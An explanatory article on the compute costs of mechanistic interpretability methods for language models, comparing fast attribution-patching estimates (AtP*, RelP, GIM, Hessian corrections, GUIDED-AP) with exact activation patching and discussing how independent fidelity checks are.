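# Cheaper interpretability analyses and how their fidelity to the original model is measured

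## What an exact analysis costs and what counts as an independent check

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's internal numbers, and nobody records what those numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. The most direct test is to change a part, run the network again and see how the output changes. A large language model has so many parts that running it once for each can take more computing than anyone is willing to pay for.

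Researchers have therefore developed analyses that take less compute. Some estimate the result of the direct test without running it, some run it on only a few parts of the network, and some study a simpler model in place of the network. The fidelity of an analysis is how closely it matches the original model. An analysis can match well on one test and badly on another, so a claim of fidelity means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

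### Components, edges and circuits

The language models in this research are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its results back to it. A layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the last token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The intermediate numbers that any part of the model produces are called its activations.

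Researchers usually treat heads and MLP blocks as the components, the parts they study separately. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. An edge carries the output of one component to a later one. Since every component adds to the same stream, each has an edge to all those after it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives a total of 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. Each head takes in the stream three times, as a query, a key and a value (the first two determine which tokens it attends to, the third what it copies), and each of these counts as a separate edge. If the embedded input is included as a source and the logits as the final destination, the heads receive 31,320 edges, the MLP blocks 1,014 and the logits 157.

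A circuit is a subset of a model's components or edges that, according to some analysis, produces a given behaviour. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences about one person giving something to another, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads.

### Features and the networks that learn them

Heads and neurons (the single units inside an MLP block) are easy to count but often hard to describe. Sharkey and colleagues recount that one neuron or head may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space, each meant to stand for one concept.

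A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such directions from a large sample of activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained a public collection of them for Google's Gemma 2 models. In slightly simplified notation, an SAE turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector f = σ(Wx + b), where σ sets small entries to zero, and then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Vf + c. The columns of V are the learned directions. Training minimises

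‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where the first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation and the second counts the active features, at a price of λ each. A higher λ gives fewer active features and usually a worse reconstruction.

An SAE describes activations at one place in the model but doesn't show how the model computed them. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time, like an SAE. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that tracing an SAE feature back through an MLP block is very messy, because a typical feature combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder lets researchers trace the feature through a wider but more sparsely active approximation of the block instead.

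### Activation patching on one sentence

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Activation patching needs a second, counterfactual prompt that differs in the relevant respect. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes the model assign about equal probability to "Mary" and "John".

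The score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

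The procedure then runs as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Run the model on the Sally sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the John sentence and record the logit difference, say 3.5.
3. Run it on the John sentence again, overwrite one head's output with the value saved from the Sally sentence, and let all later layers recompute.
4. Record the new logit difference. If it is 1.5, patching that head had an effect of −2.

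In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) average this effect over many prompt pairs and take the absolute value of the average as the component's contribution. Patching a single edge changes only what one later component receives and leaves the rest of the stream alone.

The choice of counterfactual determines what the experiment can find. Both sentences above call for a person's name, so patching between them will miss any component that signals that a name should come next. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other ways to alter such sentences. Replacing the names but keeping the grammar lets patching find where the model represents the names, and swapping the giver and the receiver lets it find where the model tracks who receives the object.

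Patching is one form of ablation, the general term for replacing activations so that they no longer carry the original information. The crudest form sets them to zero. Zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the activations' usual average, which may be why Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each sentence template. This removed the information about which name was which but kept the grammar. Values from a single counterfactual prompt also have the advantage that the model actually produces them. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues prefer these values for most of the experiments in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

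The result also depends on the direction of patching. Putting counterfactual values into the original run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting original values into the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose component C needs both A and B. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, corrupting A alone does nothing, but restoring it alone recovers the behaviour. Such redundancy occurs in practice, as Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when the usual heads fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, so patching would show only about 30% of the original component's contribution. An exact measurement therefore gives the effect of one intervention, not the component's overall importance.

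### Counting the runs

Steps 1 and 2 happen once per prompt pair, while steps 3 and 4 happen once per component for each pair. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, so a hundred pairs need 156 × 100 = 15,600 patched runs, plus 200 ordinary runs. The table extends the count to smaller units and larger models. The number of edges for Gemma 2 2B, Google's model of about two billion parameters, comes from Sun (2025), *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. The number of neurons for Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, comes from Kramár and colleagues.

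| Unit to patch | Model | Number of units | Patched runs for 100 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | GPT-2 small | 156 | 15,600 |
| The same, separately at each of 14 tokens | GPT-2 small | 2,184 | 218,400 |
| Edges | GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 3,249,100 |
| Edges | Gemma 2 2B | over 79,000 | over 7.9 million |
| Neurons at each of 1,024 tokens | Chinchilla 70B | 2.7 billion | 270 billion |

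At a hundred runs a second, the first row takes under three minutes and the edges of GPT-2 small take nine hours. There is therefore little reason to approximate when analyzing coarse units in small models. The last row would take more than 85 years at that speed, which a 70-billion-parameter model does not reach on ordinary hardware.

There are also many features, but most are zero on any given token, and a feature that is zero on both prompts needs no patch. The narrowest SAEs that cover all of Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 features each, at three places in each of 26 layers, or about 1.28 million features per token. If 60 features were active in each SAE, roughly the upper limit in the SAEs studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), about 4,700 would be active per token on each prompt.

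All these counts are for testing units one at a time. A circuit is a set of units, and the effect of removing two edges together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Testing every subset of 32,491 edges is infeasible, and Sun notes that the exact search for a smallest sufficient circuit is intractable. Even measuring the effect of every single edge is often impractical. Mueller and colleagues ran exact edge patching on only the two smallest of their benchmark's four language models because of the time it took.

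### Memory, training and labels

Besides model runs, these analyses need memory. Patching requires saved activations, and methods that use gradients must also keep a run's intermediate results until the backward pass is finished. One method in the benchmark learns which edges to keep by training a mask over all of them at once, and memory limited this method, too, to the two smallest models.

Feature dictionaries require computation for training before any analysis starts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and often for several places within it, so the computation needed rises with the depth and width of the model. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) repeats a warning from Sharkey and colleagues that an SAE can have more parameters than the model it decomposes. For Gemma Scope,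 Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs in the main release, with over 30 million features in total, and used more than a fifth of the computation that went into training GPT-3. They also wrote about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes), because regenerating the data for each new SAE would have taken more resources. Training a single SAE is more manageable. They report 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens for one with 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, and at that speed the usual eight billion tokens take about a day.

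The features are learned without names, so they then need labels. Paulo and colleagues show a language model 40 short passages on which a feature is active and ask it for a description. They estimate that this costs $200 for a million features, so labelling all 30 million in Gemma Scope would cost around $6,000. Checking the labels costs more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending $5 to write 540 descriptions and $45 to score them. At that rate, scoring descriptions of 30 million features would cost about $2.5 million. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent tests and revises its own descriptions at 34 times the cost of a one-shot label, though with a small model this is only $0.006 a feature. Prices depend heavily on which model does the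 labelling, so the figures from these three papers are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Where the savings come from

Approximating the effect of patching each component saves the most computation. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all components at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, so 100 pairs need 300 passes however many components there are. One can also search fewer candidates, for example by patching whole layers first and looking inside only those that matter. Lower numerical precision reduces the computation for each run or the storage for each value. Gemma Scope stored activations at 32 bits per number, and using 16 would have halved the disk space. Using fewer prompts reduces computation in proportion but may miss a component that matters only for some sentences. Another option is to study a substitute, such as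 a copy of the model in which transcoders replace the MLP blocks.

These shortcuts fail in different ways, so a check that suits one can be useless for another. A gradient estimate can misjudge a component that exact patching would have identified correctly. With a substitute model, every measurement may be exact, yet the original model may work differently.

### Degrees of independence

A measurement is independent of a method if its result does not come from the method's own scores, or from the objective and data used to fit the method. Many published measurements are not independent in this sense. One example is the share of influence that a graph of features accounts for, when the influence estimates come from the same graph. Another is an SAE's reconstruction error on its training data. That error is useful to know, but it can be a misleading guide to how much the reconstructions affect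 the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly similar reconstruction errors for SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. When they put the reconstructions back into the running model, the residual stream reconstructions consistently damaged its predictions more than the others did.

Circuit searches have the same problem, though less obviously. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, removes an edge whenever doing so changes the model's output distribution by less than a set threshold. If the resulting circuit then reproduces that distribution on the same prompts with the same kind of ablation, the match confirms only that the search worked by its own criterion. Mueller and colleagues found a related effect when comparing methods. Circuits found with counterfactual ablation scored better than those found with mean ablation when the benchmark also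 used counterfactual ablation. They had expected this, partly because the search and the benchmark then use the same kind of ablation.

Checks vary in how independent they are of the estimate they test. The least independent kind computes the same quantity exactly, for instance by running activation patching on the components that a gradient method ranks highest. This shows how accurate the estimate is for those components, but it misses any that the estimate wrongly ranked near the bottom. The exact value also depends on the same prompts, ablation and score as the estimate.

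Repeating the test on unseen prompts helps show whether a finding applies to the behaviour in general or only to a particular sample. The check is stronger when the new prompts differ more from the original ones. The private test set in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses names and objects that do not appear in the public sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) goes further by scoring circuits on different versions of the task, such as passive sentences or stories with a third person.

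Changing the intervention or metric guards against results that hold under only one experimental choice. A circuit that holds up under both mean and counterfactual ablation is better supported than one that holds up under only one of them. If the two methods give different results, it can be hard to tell which result is misleading, because they remove different information.

Comparing an analysis with a known answer comes close to an independent check in a small network that researchers built or trained to follow a known algorithm. For ordinary language models, the answer used for comparison is usually an earlier human analysis. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared an AI agent's explanations with six published circuit analyses and found two problems. The language model behind the agent showed signs of having memorised at least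 one of the published findings, so agreement was weak evidence that the agent's experiments had worked. The human analyses could also be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study had described one attention head in a small model as attending to the previous token, but on 150 passages of ordinary text that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

Researchers can test a prediction in the original model without a reference answer. Suppose an analysis of a substitute model suggests that a certain feature marks John as the name already repeated. Suppressing that feature in the original model should then make "John" a more likely completion, though the prediction could easily turn out to be wrong. If it succeeds, it is strong evidence for the analysis, provided it was specific and made before the experiment. The evidence is weaker when the intervention is so strong that applying it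 to almost any feature would have changed the output, which is why Paulo and colleagues compare interventions of equal strength.

A proof is the only one of these checks that can cover every input in a defined set without running the model on each of them. It establishes just the stated claim, which might be that the circuit's output stays within some distance of the model's for all sentences of a certain form. It doesn't show whether that claim answers the question researchers had about the model.

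## Comparing fast estimates with exact interventions

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component because a patch can affect everything the model computes afterwards. Attribution patching avoids these runs by estimating all the effects from the slope of the score, as if the score changed in a straight line. Activation patching is the natural check on these estimates because it measures the same effects exactly.

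### A slope for every component

Let M(a) be the score, such as a logit difference, as a function of one component's activation a on the original prompt. On the counterfactual prompt the component has the activation a′, and δ = a′ − a is the difference. Exact patching measures

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Over a short enough distance, a smooth curve is close to its tangent. Keeping only the first-order term of the Taylor series around a gives the attribution patching estimate

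Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

A head's activation a is a list of numbers, and the gradient ∇M(a) contains the slope of M with respect to each one. The dot product multiplies each slope by the matching difference and adds the results.

For example, the estimate is too high when M(a) = a − a²/4 and a patch moves a from 0 to 1. The slope, 1 − a/2, is 1 at a = 0, so the estimate is 1. The true effect is 0.75 because the slope decreases as a increases.

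Two forward passes and one backward pass provide all the values in the formula for every component. The forward pass on the counterfactual prompt gives every a′, and the one on the original prompt gives every a. The backward pass gives the gradient of the score at every activation, working from the score towards the input and using the chain rule to compute each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it. The only remaining step is one dot product per component. A larger model makes each pass slower but doesn't add any passes.

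Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). A component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so patching the edge from component u to component v shifts v's input by exactly the change in u's output. With h for v's input, the estimate is

(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂M/∂hᵥ

In GPT-2 small, EAP combines 157 differences at the sending end with 445 gradients at the receiving end to compute estimates for all 32,491 edges. It then sorts the edges by the absolute value of their estimates and keeps the top k as the circuit.

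The method requires a score whose slope is not zero in the unpatched run. For ACDC, Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original. In the unpatched run, the divergence is zero, its minimum, so its slope is also zero and every estimate would be zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task scores such as the logit difference.

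Averaging over prompts raises a smaller problem. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, although they define the exact contribution as the absolute value of the average. This keeps positive and negative estimates from cancelling, which could hide an important component, but it also makes a component whose true effects do cancel look more important than it is.

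### How close the plain estimate comes

Syed and colleagues made an early check on a small four-layer, attention-only model that completes the documentation of Python functions. They measured the exact effect of patching each edge and compared it with the estimate, finding an R² of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which they took to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects, but this reading is rough because noise in the estimates also lowers the slope. For the edges with the largest discrepancies, they moved the activation gradually from its original to its counterfactual value and found curves that flattened, as in the example above. EAP still ranked edges well enough to recover hand-found circuits better than ACDC on average.

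Later results range from almost perfect agreement to none. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested about 5,000 SAE features in two layers of GPT-2 small, using 50 prompts from the Mary-and-John task, known as indirect object identification (IOI). The estimates correlated with exact patching at 0.9996 or higher in both layers. Patching one feature usually changes the residual stream only slightly, which is probably why the linear approximation is so accurate there.

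The estimate can be accurate in one model and inaccurate in another on the same data. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They sampled 10,000 steps from LIBERO-10, a set of recorded manipulation tasks, and altered the instructions by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions, naming absent objects or deleting the text. They estimated how much each layer's attention output affected the error in the predicted movement, and measured the exact effect for some layers by patching them. The estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

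Instructions with a reversed direction, such as "left" for "right", caused the largest errors in π0.5. In four layers the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were negative and in places hundreds of times larger. Leaving these instructions out raised the rank correlation from 0.10 to 0.25 but barely changed the ordinary correlation. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers between the patch and the output. Depth alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the models, since GR00T's action module has 32 layers and the estimates were still reliable there. Anyone using attribution patching on a new model therefore needs to patch at least some of its components exactly.

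### Repairs to the backward pass

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that the estimate had ranked too low and found two common causes. One is saturated attention. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token from its query and that token's key, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one token already has nearly all the weight, a small change in its score barely changes the weights, so the slope of the weight with respect to the score is close to zero. For example, with two tokens and a score gap of 7, the higher-scoring token has a weight of 0.999. A patch that reverses the gap moves nearly all the weight to the other token, but an estimate based on the starting slope predicts a change of only 0.013.

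Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax and uses the gradient only for what follows. For queries it works like this:

1. Save the queries from the counterfactual prompt, and the keys and attention weights from the original prompt.
2. Combine the counterfactual queries with the original keys and apply the softmax. This gives the exact attention weights that each patched query would produce.
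3. Multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the score with respect to those weights.

Keys need the same correction, but patching one key can change the attention of every later token. Computing each case separately would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length, so Kramár and colleagues developed a version that takes no more computation than ordinary attention. The full correction takes less computation than two forward passes.

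The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the score, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, one tenth of the true value.

AtP* counters this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer and blocks the gradient through that layer. Suppose the model has six layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and the other four passes each give 0.1. GradDrop adds the absolute values and divides by one less than the number of layers, which gives 10.4/5, or about 2.1. This estimate isn't strictly more accurate, but it is high enough for the component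 to get an exact check. The extra computation grows with the number of layers.

On one pair of prompts with Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from the softmax repair. Among the MLP nodes, GradDrop corrected the ranks of a few that had been badly misranked. Two of the three nodes with the largest corrections had direct effects more than five times their total effects, as the cancellation explanation predicts, but the third had no direct effect.

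*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient throughout the network with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The method, relevance patching, multiplies δ by this coefficient. It computes the coefficient with a backward pass that treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the factor by which layer normalisation rescales the residual stream. Where two inputs multiply each other, each gets half the credit. The method still requires two forward passes and one backward pass.

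RelP's rule for GELU, a common activation function in MLP neurons, shows when this helps. GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) that rises from 0 to 1. At x = 2, the factor is 0.977 and the output is 1.95. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 1.95, but the ordinary gradient, 1.085, predicts a fall of 2.17. RelP treats the factor as fixed at 0.977, so it correctly predicts 1.95. But if a patch changes x from 2 to −2, the output falls by 2.00, while RelP predicts 3.91 and the ordinary gradient predicts 4.34.

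Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. The counterfactual prompts swapped the two names. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The evidence covers only one task with three sentence templates, and correlation ignores scale, so estimates that were all twice too large could still have a correlation of 1. Treating attention weights as constants also misses any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that this can discard crucial information.

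Edin and colleagues let the gradient pass through the attention weights but change how it does so. They start from a case in which exact patching itself gives a misleading answer. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens that carry the same information. Removing either token's attention score moves the weight to the other token, and the output stays the same. Only removing both has an effect. With s for the attention weights and g for the slope of the output with respect to each weight, the slope for attention score j is

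sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If all the tokens with substantial weight carry the same information, their g values are equal and the slope almost disappears. A method called gradient interaction modifications (GIM) recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. This spreads the weight over more tokens, including some with different information, so the differences between g values no longer vanish. GIM also treats the layer normalisation factor as a constant.

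GIM's last change corrects double counting. Suppose an input X = 3 produces a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, whose product is 180. Setting X to zero removes 180, but the gradient predicts 360 because it counts the full product twice, once through the query and once through the key. GIM halves the gradient at such multiplications, which is correct for a patch that changes both the query and the key. If a patch set only the query to zero, the ordinary gradient would correctly give 180, while the halved one would give 90.

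GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several components together, so comparing it with exact patching of single components is not quite the right test. Zhang and Wang made that comparison, measuring the error on the five most important heads, and GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The results also depend on the choice of error measure. In their comparison on 20 factual prompts with Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the relative error across attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, and their own version of AtP* reduced it to 2.9%.

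### Following the curve

Integrated gradients, an older method, avoids relying on the slope at one point. It moves the activation from a to a′ in S small steps, computes the gradient at each step and multiplies the average gradient by δ. In the example M(a) = a − a²/4, the slope falls steadily from 1 to 0.5, so its average is 0.75, which equals the exact effect. For any smooth score, the result approaches the exact effect as the steps get smaller, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

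Applying a ten-step estimate to each component separately takes more computation than exact patching. Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days for one task. Exact patching needs 1,024 forward passes per prompt and has no approximation error.

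EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues developed for edges, avoids this extra computation by changing all activations together. Each step blends the two prompts' activations, or in another version only their embedded inputs, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all edges. S steps therefore take S forward and backward passes per prompt, however many edges there are. However, the method doesn't measure the effect of patching one edge alone. For example, if the score is M = ab and the patch changes both a and b from 1 to 0, changing either alone lowers the score by 1. Along the joint path, the average slope for each is 1/2, so EAP-IG gives each an effect of −1/2. These effects add up to the correct joint effect of −1, but neither matches the −1 that exact patching gives for each variable alone.

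Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor series:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each slope changes as the activation changes. It is too large to write out for a real model, but the formula uses only the product Hδ. A program can compute this product with one additional backward pass, by taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result. In the example, the second derivative is −1/2, so the extra term is −1/4 and the corrected estimate is 0.75. The correction is exact here because the curve is quadratic and has no higher-order terms.

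Dividing the size of the extra term by the size of the first estimate gives their reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

The score is 0.25 in the example, meaning that the second-order term is a quarter of the estimate. When the score is near 1, the second-order term is about as large as the estimate and could change its sign. A low score does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate. For M(a) = a − a³/3 and the same patch from 0 to 1, the second derivative at the start is zero, so the score is 0, but the estimate is 1 and the true effect is 2/3.

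The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the correction at the start of each. For the cubic curve with K = 2, the first step contributes 0.5 and the second 0.25, for a total of 0.75. The error falls by a factor of four, from 1/3 to 1/12. In general, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K², provided the curvature doesn't change too abruptly along the path.

The relevant curvature is that of the whole network after the patch. Zhang and Wang compared it with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function in three models. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the activation function alone left errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

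They then tested 14 combinations of model and task. Besides IOI, the tasks were factual completion ("The Eiffel Tower is located in") and greater-than, where the model has to complete a sentence about a war that began in, say, 1741 with a later year. The table shows some of these combinations. The error is averaged over the five heads with the largest exact effects and given as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

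| Model and task | Prompts | Attribution patching | Hessian correction, 1 step | Hessian correction, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 100 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 200 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 280 | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual | 55 | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 50 | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
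| Gemma 2 9B, factual | 55 | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

In Pythia-410M on IOI, the single-step correction more than doubled the error because the patch was so large that the curvature at its start poorly predicted the rest of the path. With five steps, the correction was little better than plain attribution patching. By Zhang and Wang's count, five steps of their method take as much compute as ten steps of integrated gradients. At equal compute, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and theirs did better on the other two. They also report that their method beat a 35-step run of integrated gradients on Pythia-410M with less than a third of the compute, but the ten-step run had a lower error than either.

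With enough steps, integrated gradients should converge on the exact effect, but on Pythia-410M its error rose from 17.3% with ten steps to 18.5% with 35. On the factual task in Gemma 2 2B, a 40% error remained. Curvature along the path is unlikely to explain errors that persist with finer steps. The gradient calculation and the exact runs may differ in some other way. If so, approximating the curve more closely won't help.

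When the correction works, it can change which heads a researcher would pick. In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 ranked 7th of 144 by exact effect on 50 IOI prompts. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.17 instead of the true 0.77 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 had already marked it as suspect.

The score is less precise as a general warning sign. On 3,600 measurements in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Zhang and Wang propose screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only those with a high score. On GPT-2 small, they report 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. But the one-step correction is half of δᵀHδ, which the score already contains,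 so computing the score also gives the correction. Flagging can save work only if the flagged components then get a method that takes more computation, such as the multi-step correction or an exact patch.

### Spending part of the budget on exact runs

Exact patching takes only one forward pass per component, so the simplest correction is to exactly patch the components with the largest estimated effects. Kramár and colleagues do this in descending order of estimate, which removes false positives. To look for important components the estimate missed, they patch random subsets of the rest and use the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any remaining effect.

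*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces GUIDED-AP, which uses each exact run to correct more than one estimate. The run reveals the error in one component's estimate, which can help correct the estimates for other components if their errors are similar. The method relies on the observation that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign.

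Suppose exact measurements of three components give errors (exact effect minus estimate) of −0.10, −0.12 and −0.25, where the last is for the component from the first example. The median error is −0.12. Three other components have estimates of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and their true effects, which nobody has measured, are 0.39, 0.20 and 0.05. These estimates are off by 0.12 on average. Adding the median error to each estimate gives 0.38, 0.18 and 0.08, which reduces the average error to 0.02. Adding the mean error, −0.157, would leave an average error of 0.037, because the one large error pulls the mean away from the typical error.

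The full procedure for one prompt with 256 exact measurements is:

1. Run attribution patching on all the neurons in a layer.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly and take the median error.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates exactly.
5. Add the median error to every estimate that is still unmeasured.

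The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma 2 9B.

Their main comparison gives the competing method the same running time and lets it spend all of that time on exact measurements of the largest estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, they tested three layers of 14,336 neurons each, with 100 prompts per task. GUIDED-AP reduced the mean absolute error by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject-verb agreement. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in its Qwen3-32B, though the 32B tests used only 10 to 40 prompts per task.

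A smaller comparison included the other corrections, using 30 prompts per task in Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the total absolute error as a percentage of the total absolute effect, and the running time in seconds per layer. The Hessian correction and integrated gradients each corrected the estimates for 256 neurons.

| Method | IOI error | IOI time | Factual error | Factual time | Agreement error | Agreement time |
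|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 | 0.91% | 1.7 |
| AtP* with exact checks | 1.29% | 3.5 | 1.72% | 2.7 | 0.90% | 2.6 |
| Hessian correction, 1 step | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 | 1.03% | 18.8 |
| Hessian correction, 4 steps | 1.31% | 131.5 | 1.76% | 131.6 | 0.93% | 132.0 |
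| Integrated gradients, 4 points | 1.31% | 73.8 | 1.76% | 73.3 | 0.92% | 73.3 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 | 0.72% | 1.6 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0 | 125.2 | 0 | 53.4 | 0 | 69.2 |

The four-step Hessian correction took longer than patching every neuron exactly. GUIDED-AP shares two of its three authors with the Hessian paper, and they had little reason to make that method look slow. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, GUIDED-AP found that one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements. In that case, measuring a component exactly is faster and more accurate than correcting its estimate.

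The Hessian method is much faster when it handles all components in one product. Zhang and Wang report 2.2 seconds per prompt for Pythia-410M, against 0.8 for attribution patching. But this product mixes each component's own curvature with its interactions with the others. Zhang and colleagues found that on IOI in Qwen3-8B, with all 1,152 heads included, the combined interaction terms for a typical head were 77 times as large as its own curvature. Results for smaller models suggest that the fast version can still improve the estimates, but it doesn't compute the single-component correction that the theory describes.

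GUIDED-AP's advantage is smaller than the percentages make it seem, because plain attribution patching was already within 2% by this measure. Both GUIDED-AP and the exact checks found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so a researcher who only wants a short list gains little from GUIDED-AP. For a researcher who needs the whole set of effects, the time saved depends on the accuracy required. To get the average error on IOI in Gemma 2 9B below 1%, exact checks took 16.4 seconds per layer and GUIDED-AP took 2.1. On subject-verb agreement, 32 exact checks reached the same target in 0.4 seconds, a third of GUIDED-AP's time. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

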